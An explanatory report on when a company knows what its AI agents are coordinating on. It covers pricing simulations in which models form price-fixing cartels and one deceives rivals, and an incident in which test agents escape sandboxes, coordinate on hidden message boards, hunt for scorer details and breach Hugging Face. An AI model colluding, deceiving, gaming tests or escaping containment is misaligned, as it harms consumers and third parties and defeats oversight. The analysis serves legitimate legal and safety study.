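# When a deployer knows what its AI agents are coordinating on, and when it should

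## What does it mean for a company to know what its agents are doing?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by using tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some let software set their prices. When an agent harms someone, the company's legal position often depends on what the company knew. Knowledge matters in competition law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and criminal law, but these fields differ in which facts matter and how sure of them the company had to be.

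A deployer is the company or person that runs an AI agent for its own purposes. The developer is the company that trained the model or built the agent, and it is also a deployer if it runs its own agents internally. A third party is anyone outside those companies who is harmed, such as a shopper who overpays or a firm whose servers an agent breaks into. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines a deployer, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The same article lists interaction with other AI systems as a possible source of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so European legislators already treat contact between systems as something a company can anticipate.

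*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of lawyers, explains that developers and deployers can divide risk between themselves by contract, but third parties generally cannot enforce that contract. Third parties have to rely on the general law, where the deployer's knowledge becomes important. That knowledge is likely to be incomplete. The working group observed that developers shape an agent's underlying behavior but have limited insight into its eventual use, while companies closer to the use know more about it but have less influence over the underlying behavior.

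### Coordination between agents

Agents coordinate when they adjust their behavior to one another, by exchanging messages or watching each other's actions. Most coordination is harmless, and it is often the reason for running several agents, as when one coding agent hands parts of a job to others and assembles the results. For an Australian government study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies and found that few were deliberately connecting agents across their business as of mid-2026. Agents working for different people in one organization could still come into contact through shared documents, calendars or code, without the deployer having decided to connect them.

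Harmful coordination is usually called collusion, but definitions differ. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the word when autonomous agents cooperate in an undesired manner, without specifying who must object. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) quotes a definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, under which agents collude if they act to benefit jointly while harming a victim. It adds that the agents need not be rational or strategic, since only the actual harm matters. This victim-centered definition fits questions of liability better, because the deployer may not object to the collusion. Reid and colleagues point out that algorithmic collusion, unlike most failures of multi-agent systems, typically benefits the deploying company at consumers' expense. A company therefore has less reason to investigate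 an agent that raises its profits by fixing prices than one that deletes its database.

In this report, words like "agree" and "collude" describe patterns of behavior. Reid and colleagues use them the same way and say they don't mean to suggest that agents have human-like understanding or intent. The law treats AI agents as things and applies instead to the person or company behind them. IMDA's group thought that when an agent follows its instructions, existing doctrines can "look through" it to whoever gave them. If the agent departs from its instructions, there may be no human intention behind the particular act, and other evidence is needed to establish what the company's people knew.

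### From intent to liability without fault

The best-known attempt to put states of mind in order is the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), its provisions on mental states have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that they were meant to replace words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", with four defined terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The scale below adds willful blindness and liability without fault, and replaces negligence with constructive knowledge, the more general idea. Every step uses the same example of a dog owner and a bitten neighbor.

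| Basis of liability | What it means | The dog owner |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person acts in order to bring the result about | She sets the dog on the neighbor |
| Actual knowledge | The person believes the relevant fact, and it is true | She opens the gate to let the dog out, aware that it will almost certainly bite the neighbor standing there |
| Willful blindness | The person strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it | She suspects that the dog bites people at night, and throws away a letter from animal control unopened so as not to find out |
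| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway | She has seen the dog lunge at strangers, and walks it unmuzzled through a crowded hallway |
| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable person in that position would have known, so the law treats this one as knowing | The dog has snapped at visitors for months, and she has never given it a thought |
| Liability without fault | The person's state of mind is irrelevant | The dog was always gentle, and a statute makes her pay for its first bite |

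"Knowledge" has a slightly looser meaning here than in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) retells a case by Gideon Rosen in which a man poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar labeled as arsenic. Many philosophers would deny that the man knows he has arsenic, because his belief is true but poorly justified, yet he seems no less to blame. Similarly, an engineer who correctly concludes from thin evidence that two agents are fixing prices has actual knowledge in the table's sense.

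Willful blindness has no separate place in the Model Penal Code, which folds awareness of a high probability into knowledge. Elsewhere the test varies.

The biggest drop on the scale is between recklessness and constructive knowledge, because recklessness and every level above it require proof of what the person was actually thinking. Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards" a risk, while a negligent person only "should be aware" of one. Negligence under the Code still requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is more than the ordinary carelessness that makes a person pay damages in a civil case. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness.

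Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for AI, uses a dog case to show how warnings make carelessness more culpable. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs in a California apartment building. They got out of control or threatened people and other dogs about thirty times, and Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbor. The California Supreme Court held that the relevant form of murder required her to be aware that her conduct endangered another person's life, but not to think death highly probable. An owner with the same dogs and no warnings would have been much harder to convict.

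Liability without fault takes two forms, strict and vicarious. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm from its own product or activity, however careful it was. IMDA's paper gives the example of *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case in which a reservoir burst and flooded a neighboring mine. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong because of their relationship. For example, a courier firm pays for the damage when its driver hits a car on a delivery round. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) distinguishes both from negligent supervision, where a company is liable for failing to take reasonable care in monitoring or controlling an agent. A company can defend itself against a claim of negligent supervision by showing that it monitored its agents reasonably well, but this would not by itself defeat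 a claim of strict or vicarious liability.

### Four things a deployer may know

A state of mind must also be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main example is John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. John might know he is pressing a button but think it is a light switch. He might know it starts the treadmill but not that anyone is on it. Philosophers therefore ask separately about awareness of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The Model Penal Code similarly requires a mental state for each material element of an offense, whether conduct, a surrounding circumstance or a result.

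A deployer whose agents coordinate can know four different things: that the agents communicate at all, what they communicate about, that their conduct is unlawful or dangerous, and that a third party is being harmed.

Suppose a retailer's network records show that its purchasing agent exchanged four hundred messages with a supplier's agent overnight. The retailer knows that the two agents communicate, but not whether they are settling delivery times or dividing up customers. Reading the messages will usually reveal which, but Reid and colleagues describe covert signals that agents could send through their choice of words or the size and timing of their bids.

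An engineer may read every message and still not see anything wrong. "We both hold at 12" can look like ordinary bargaining to someone who has never studied competition law. That ignorance often matters little, because not knowing the law is rarely a defense. Under the Model Penal Code, a person generally need not know that the conduct is an offense. Just Security's guide notes exceptions, such as some copyright and export-control crimes, for which prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Failing to recognize a danger is different, because it is ignorance of fact. If an engineer sees two agents swapping passwords but has no idea that the passwords open a customer database, that can change how blameworthy the engineer is.

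A company lawyer who reads the same line about 12 will recognize price-fixing at once, but she will not know from the message whether anyone has overpaid. The rival's agent may have undercut the deal later, or a manager may have overridden the price. Philosophers in the Stanford entry also disagree about how specific a belief in harm needs to be. Some would blame John only if he foresaw the kind of injury Mary suffered, and others think it enough that he foresaw somebody getting hurt.

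A company can also learn the effect of its agents' behavior before it understands the cause. Reid and colleagues describe an online marketplace where each seller's agent finds that rivals match every price cut and often follow a rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level, although the sellers' agents have never sent each other messages. A seller could learn that its customers are overpaying and search its records for an agreement, but find none because the agents never made one.

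Not knowing is sometimes a person's own fault. John may have thrown away the operating booklet, or ignored a sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes him blameworthy. Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he realized, when he threw away the booklet, that he was doing wrong and might be leaving himself ignorant of something important. Their opponents think it can be enough that he was able to find out. Willful blindness comes close to meeting both standards, since the person suspects the truth and avoids learning it, but constructive knowledge meets only the second. Anyone persuaded by Rosen and Zimmerman will think that relying on constructive knowledge means blaming people for thoughts they never had, and will want some other reason, such as compensating victims or encouraging care, before making a company pay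 on that basis.

### A pricing agreement that nobody ordered

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. It is plausible because in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), profit-maximizing agents with a private channel had agreed on price floors by the third round of a simulated market.

A shop uses an agent to price one of its products, and so does a rival. Competition would keep the price at 10. The two agents exchange messages and agree to charge 12, though nobody at the shop has told its agent to do anything of the kind. The shop sells 1,000 units a day and the arrangement lasts 60 days. Its customers therefore overpay by 2,000 a day, or 120,000 in total. (The rival's customers overpay too, and people who would have bought at 10 go without. The figure leaves both groups out.)

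The messages sit in a log that nobody reads. After 20 days, when the overcharge has reached 40,000, a monitor (a person or program that reviews what agents write and do) raises an alert. An engineer closes the alert, and the price stays at 12.

The example doesn't specify what the alert said or what the engineer was thinking. The alert may have reported only unusual traffic with an outside agent, or quoted the agreement. The engineer may have read the messages and seen nothing wrong, cleared the alert without reading it at the end of a long shift, or guessed what was in the log and chosen not to look. Senior managers learn of the arrangement on day 60, after customers have overpaid by a further 80,000.

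## What do AI agents coordinate on without being told to?

The shop in the example never told its agent to fix a price. The closest real experiment is a pricing game that Anthropic published in August 2026. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, an economic model in which each seller chooses a price and customers favor the cheapest. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version with identical goods, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

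In some runs the agents had a private channel, which one agent used in the first round to warn that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and to offer to coordinate on "who covers which niches". The price floors were in place by round 3. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic's post shows that agents with a plain profit goal can collude, but not how often they do, because it doesn't give the model, the prompt or the number of runs.

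### Agreements and parallel prices

With the channel, the agents reached an express agreement, in which one seller proposed a price floor in words and others accepted. Without it, they priced in parallel, each setting its own price after seeing what the others charged. Parallel pricing is often innocent, as when two petrol stations both charge more because their fuel costs have risen. But it can also keep prices high, as in the online marketplace that Reid and colleagues described.

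*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market of four sellers to show why sellers might keep prices high without being told to. If all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller that undercuts the other three can earn 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. If the others respond by dropping to the competitive price, everyone earns about 0.08 per round, 0.12 less than before, so the seller that undercut has lost its gain by the second round of retaliation. A seller can learn that undercutting doesn't pay from the price history alone, without communicating with anyone.

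Suppose the shop's agent and its rival had arrived at 12 in this way, with no agreement in the message log. Lee notes that existing antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so the overcharge may be lawful here even though the same overcharge may be unlawful if the agents had agreed to it.

### Copies of one model

Two agents can also do the same thing because they are nearly the same program. Anthropic's researchers found that agents built on the same model, with similar software around them and similar information, made very similar choices even when they had many options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

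When similar agents independently make the same choice, they aren't coordinating in the sense used here, because none is adjusting to another. Such matches make pricing evidence harder to interpret. If two retailers run the same model on the same wholesale costs, their prices may match from the first day, so the match alone is weak evidence of collusion. Similar agents also don't always help each other. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. They all adopted the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same moment and lowered their own rewards. In another experiment, agents sent a shared system 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

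If one of a deployer's agents makes a mistake, others will probably make it too. A retailer that catches one agent proposing a price floor has reason to suspect every other copy it runs in similar circumstances of doing the same. However, Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, since they will have different information and won't all be Claude models.

Copies of one model can also coordinate against their instructions. Anthropic gave three agents the same piece of software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. Most began by sabotaging their rivals. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's more capable models, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several runs the agents organized a performance contest between the languages, which nobody had suggested, and the losers gave up the job their users had assigned them. This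 coordination ended a conflict, whereas OpenAI's agents coordinated to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Vending-machine cartels

*Vending-Bench 2* tests agents over a much longer period. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Andon Labs instructs it to maximize profit and warns that it will be judged solely on its "bank account balance". In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and collaborate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

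In the July 2026 games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the agents could email each other under pseudonyms. A Ukrainian article, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), describes how one cartel began and failed. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others accepted, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated company's management and demanded a penalty.

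Management never acted on any of the reports. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) explains that every report received the same automated reply. In a real company, a manager would have received Sol's complaint, which mentioned the price agreement.

Andon Labs has tested successive Claude models, and the results went up and down within a few months. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the models up to May, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds the June comparison, and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the two latest models in the table.

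| Claude model | Test | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Vending-Bench, up to May 2026 | Created price cartels |
| Opus 4.8 | 12 other business simulations inside Andon Labs | Formed cartels in 4 |
| Fable 5 | 12 other business simulations inside Andon Labs | Formed cartels in 9 |
| Opus 5 | 6 arena games | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4 arena games | Never took part |

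Twelve runs is a small sample. If Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 formed cartels equally often, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. Part of the difference may also come from Fable 5 sending roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But Andon Labs found that the share of these emails devoted to coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

Chance is a poor explanation for the drop from six games out of six with Opus 5 to none out of four with Opus 5.5. The opponents had changed, however. Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded, and an agent's record depends on its company. In five arena runs in June, Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 4.8 might have looked blameless with only GPT-5.5 for company. Opus 5.5 does seem to have changed in its own right,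 because Andon Labs found that it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. (It went on lying to suppliers and refusing refunds, so the improvement was specific to collusion.)

### What the agents wrote about the law

The agents often recognized that collusion might be illegal. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered offering a rival a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 considered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for", decided that the simulation's rules didn't forbid it, agreed to collude and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, but TechRepublic reports that it went on to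 propose price floors and a division of products between sellers.

Andon Labs also noticed a change in the reasons agents gave for refusing to collude. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 refused, it tended to cite the risk of punishment. An agent that refuses only when it expects to be caught may behave worse where nobody is checking.

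An engineer could see a problem in these passages without training in competition law, but would need that training to see one in "We both hold at 12". The absence of such passages is weaker evidence that there is no problem. Lee cites earlier research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, and so treats agents' notes as description rather than as evidence of why they set a price.

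An agent's outgoing messages can mislead its deployer too. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which Fable 5 turned down a cartel by email, saying it "can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A deployer that checked only the emails would see the refusal. To discover the plan, it would have to read the agent's reasoning or study its prices.

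### Earlier pricing algorithms

Economists were studying this problem before language models were used to run shops. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had two programs set prices in a repeated Bertrand game with no means of communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, records what each one earns and gradually favors those that earn more. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. As Lee recounts, they also learned to punish a rival's price cut and then return to the high price, as economists expect colluding sellers to do.

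Critics have questioned whether this was collusion. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that high prices can also result when programs experiment too little to find that a lower price would be more profitable. Asker and colleagues found that whether prices end up competitive depends on the algorithm's design, in particular on whether it learns from what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge. If that is right, a deployer would need to know what kind of algorithm it had bought to foresee the result.

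*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Q-learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them, while a company can deploy a language model without costly training for its own market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested pricing agents built on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. They told the agents to maximize long-run profit, showed them recent prices and let them keep short notes, but gave them no way to communicate. Over 300 periods, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Their notes contained worries about price wars. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose, so a deployer could make collusion worse without meaning to.

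There is also evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the two programs were responding to each other, because if the software had simply made each station better at setting prices, one adopter should have been enough to raise margins. To predict the effect, a station owner would have needed to know what the competitor was using. Musolff (2022) documented price changes on Amazon consistent with sellers colluding without an agreement, and Brown and MacKay (2023) showed that prices can rise for everyone even when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology.

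### Do the results hold for mixed markets?

Most of the laboratory work used the same algorithm for every seller, which is unlikely in practice. Lee's experiment, published in October 2026, partially replicated two earlier studies, using the market from Calvano and colleagues and the style of instructions from Fish and colleagues, but with four sellers and models from four companies. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. The instructions asked each agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit and didn't mention competitors' strategies or coordination. The agents couldn't communicate, but each round they saw the last 20 rounds of prices and their own sales and profits.

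There were 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of each and 200 rounds per run. Lee measured collusion by how far average profit had moved from the competitive level toward the monopoly level:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist selling all four products.

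When all four sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none of the extra profit, but their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so many customers stopped buying. An index based on profit can therefore miss serious harm to customers.

Mixing models in a market didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini raised prices, starting and settling highest, but DeepSeek and Claude charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. A deployer could therefore benefit from a high price that its own agent did little to create.

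Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) also compared pairs of models from the same company with pairs from different companies, in a game where sellers choose quantities rather than prices. Lee reports that they found different models colluded about as much as identical ones. They also found that forbidding collusion in the agents' instructions didn't reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did. So a shop whose only safeguard is writing "do not fix prices" in its agent's instructions has little reason to think it has prevented collusion.

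### From a simulation to a real shop

These experiments make it hard for a company to argue that collusion between pricing agents was unimaginable. Anthropic, Andon Labs and Lee used different markets, and in all three a goal as ordinary as making money was enough for at least some models to collude. It is much less certain how likely a particular agent is to collude in a particular market.

The vending simulation made collusion unusually easy. A few agents sold similar drinks at one location, had each other's email addresses and answered to managers who never intervened. A real shop may face dozens of competitors, and its agent may have no way to contact theirs. The risk remains without such a channel, as Anthropic's listings board and Lee's market both show, but parallel pricing is then more likely than an express agreement. Real cartels can also attract new sellers who undercut them, whereas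 Lee's market always had the same four sellers.

It is also unclear how agents' behavior changes when they believe they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Such an agent might collude less when its customers are people. But Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it expected the simulation to punish it, and an agent like that might collude more in a shop where it sees no sign of supervision. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud but was willing to fix prices. Andon Labs speculated that what it refuses to do might depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than on how much harm the act would do.

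Newer models make the problem worse. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Andon Labs found in November that Claude Fable 5.2 identified its setting as a test and recalled the paper that described it. When a supplier went out of business, the agent treated this as a trap. Its behavior in the test is therefore weak evidence of how it would deal with a real supplier or competitor.

The study of German petrol stations avoids this difficulty because the customers paid real money, but it covered pricing software in general rather than agents built on language models. A shop using such an agent would learn most from tests that match its model, instructions and communication channels. By August 2026, a shop whose Opus 5 agent had its rivals' email addresses could have read that this model had repeatedly proposed or joined price-fixing schemes under similar conditions. A shop that switched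 to Opus 5.5 in late September and didn't give it its rivals' addresses would have had only the general warning.

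## What did OpenAI know when its agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's servers. The agents had organized the attack among themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Unlike the pricing experiments, this incident had a real victim, and OpenAI has published enough dates to show roughly who at the company noticed what, and when.

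OpenAI was both developer and deployer because it was running its own test. It wrote the instructions, controlled the computers and could read the agents' reasoning, whereas a shop that rents a pricing agent may have much less access.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. Outside lawyers had helped with the company's response, and Alabama had announced an investigation two days earlier, so OpenAI had reason to choose its words carefully. Some of its admissions are damaging, which makes them easier to believe. Its statements about what particular people didn't know are harder to check.

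### Notes on a shared server

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Some sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. Many of the agents shared one login.

On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were writing their own, using the server as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents the login, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw to do this. It had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and now believes that this behavior carried over to tasks where the tool was unavailable.

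OpenAI doesn't report that anyone at the company saw the notes on May 12 or 13. Its staff apparently knew none of the four things a deployer may know, not even that the agents were communicating. The notes were on OpenAI's own server, but a company doesn't have actual knowledge of a record merely because it stores it, as with the shop's unread message log.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents getting internet access that OpenAI had disallowed. So at least one group of employees knew by then that agents were communicating and bypassing their restrictions. OpenAI doesn't report whether the team read the messages or whom it told.

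On the same day, more than six weeks before the main attack, agents in an unrelated research project found six leaked Hugging Face login tokens belonging to other people and misused them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach, and it doesn't report that the internal team saw it.

### The June 27 alert

On June 27, a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. They also found that the agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

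This is the closest real case to the alert that the shop's engineer closed, except that OpenAI's responders investigated and found the message board. They knew that the agents were communicating, but it is less clear whether they knew what the messages contained. The day before, agents had begun sharing ways around network restrictions. They had also gained administrator access to the server, which OpenAI's staff discovered only in July.

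The advice may have seemed reasonable because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert from it will naturally look like hacking, and the responders may have thought the sandbox was containing it. But the test didn't call for agents to communicate with each other or attack the package server. The responders would also have had reason to doubt the sandbox if they knew what the internal team had seen in May, but OpenAI doesn't report whether they knew.

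### The outage and the restart

Late on July 4, heavy agent activity made the package server unavailable. The next day responders found an unauthorized account and unauthorized software on it, evidence that someone or something had taken administrator-level control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had blocked the known flaw, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

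The leaders of this response knew about a serious danger to OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them. If so, what the on-call staff learned on June 27 had not reached the people deciding what to fix eight days later. The repairs are consistent with that, since OpenAI removed the shared login from new work and restricted what agents could request from the server, but describes no measure aimed specifically at communication between agents.

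OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw and built a new message board.

The restart is the decision where it matters most who knew what. A manager who had heard only about the outage would see a compromised server that engineers had since repaired. A manager who had also heard about May 26 and June 27 would see agents that kept finding ways to communicate and escape, and would have less reason to trust the repair. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes with hindsight that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses the weaker phrase "could have", which would be much less useful to a claimant alleging negligence.

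### About 1,200 agents

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

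Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages on the board. The first breach of Hugging Face came little more than two days after that first message, so a manager who reviewed the logs once a week could easily have missed the whole build-up.

The agents were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym tasks they were stuck on. Of the test's 898 tasks, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

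Establishing what the agents had been communicating about took time, even with the records available. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on July 21, it wrote that the models were seeking test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that learning how the scorer worked was probably the more important motive.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Another saw what was happening on the board, called it "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its own reasoning and declined to join. Anyone reading these passages would have learned at once that the conduct was dangerous and that the target was a third party. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone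 at the company reading them during the attack.

The outside investigation provides only limited evidence of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI restricted it to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May notes. It also didn't cover the company's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues heard from several OpenAI researchers that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. But those conversations came after the attack, so they don't show that the researchers knew this in May.

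The researchers also relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warned that these agents made mistakes. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the recorded actions, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors use a different record.

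### How OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At that point OpenAI's staff knew about the breach, but apparently not that their own agents were responsible.

On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server's credentials. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the breach, and said it had found the address of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first broke in.

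The table shows what OpenAI's account implies about each group of people. "Not reported" means that OpenAI doesn't describe anyone in that group learning the fact, but someone may have.

| Date | Who | That agents communicated | What they communicated about | That the conduct was dangerous | That agents were harming a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Nobody identified | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
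| Around May 26 | An internal team | Yes | Unclear | Saw disallowed internet access | Not reported |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Yes | Unclear | Saw misuse of the network, but advised against stopping | Not reported |
| July 5–7 | Leaders of the response | No, according to OpenAI | No, according to OpenAI | Yes, for OpenAI's own systems | Not reported |
| July 11–13 | Nobody identified | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
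| July 17 | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Knew of the harm, but not its source |
| July 19 | Responders | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Not yet |
| July 20 | Responders | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |

More than six weeks before the breach, some OpenAI staff had actual knowledge that agents were communicating. Nobody appears to have had actual knowledge that OpenAI's agents were harming Hugging Face until a week after the breach ended. A rule based only on knowledge of communication would therefore treat OpenAI very differently from one based on knowledge of harm to the victim.

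The knowledge was also split between people. The staff who knew about the message board on June 27 didn't think it was serious enough to stop the run, and the leaders who thought the situation was serious enough to take the server offline on July 5 didn't know about the board. Whether the two groups' knowledge can be legally combined depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### Safeguards and monitors

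Two kinds of protection were missing during the July test, for different reasons.

OpenAI deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in its products, including classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and refusals to hack would have made the result meaningless. Leaving the safeguards off may have greatly changed the agents' behavior. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

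The other missing protection was monitoring of the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Before the incident, OpenAI had such monitors on many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI doesn't say the test's purpose was a reason for this gap, and a monitor can read and report on a model's reasoning without stopping the model from showing what it can do. The early notes also appeared during training, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its monitors covered those runs. If they did, they didn't lead to an effective response.

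This difference matters when judging OpenAI's fault. Somebody at the company chose to run the test without product safeguards and relied on the sandbox to contain the agents. That choice was harder to defend after May 26, because staff had by then seen agents getting out. In OpenAI's favor, the July escape used a flaw nobody had known about, and the company had just repaired the previous one. Those facts are less of an excuse for the absence of monitors, because monitors are most useful when a sandbox fails unexpectedly.

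OpenAI states that its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This supports an argument that OpenAI could have known in time. However, OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior, so a monitor running in early July might not have done as well. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, staff correctly traced a tool's alert to agents using a message board, but the run continued.

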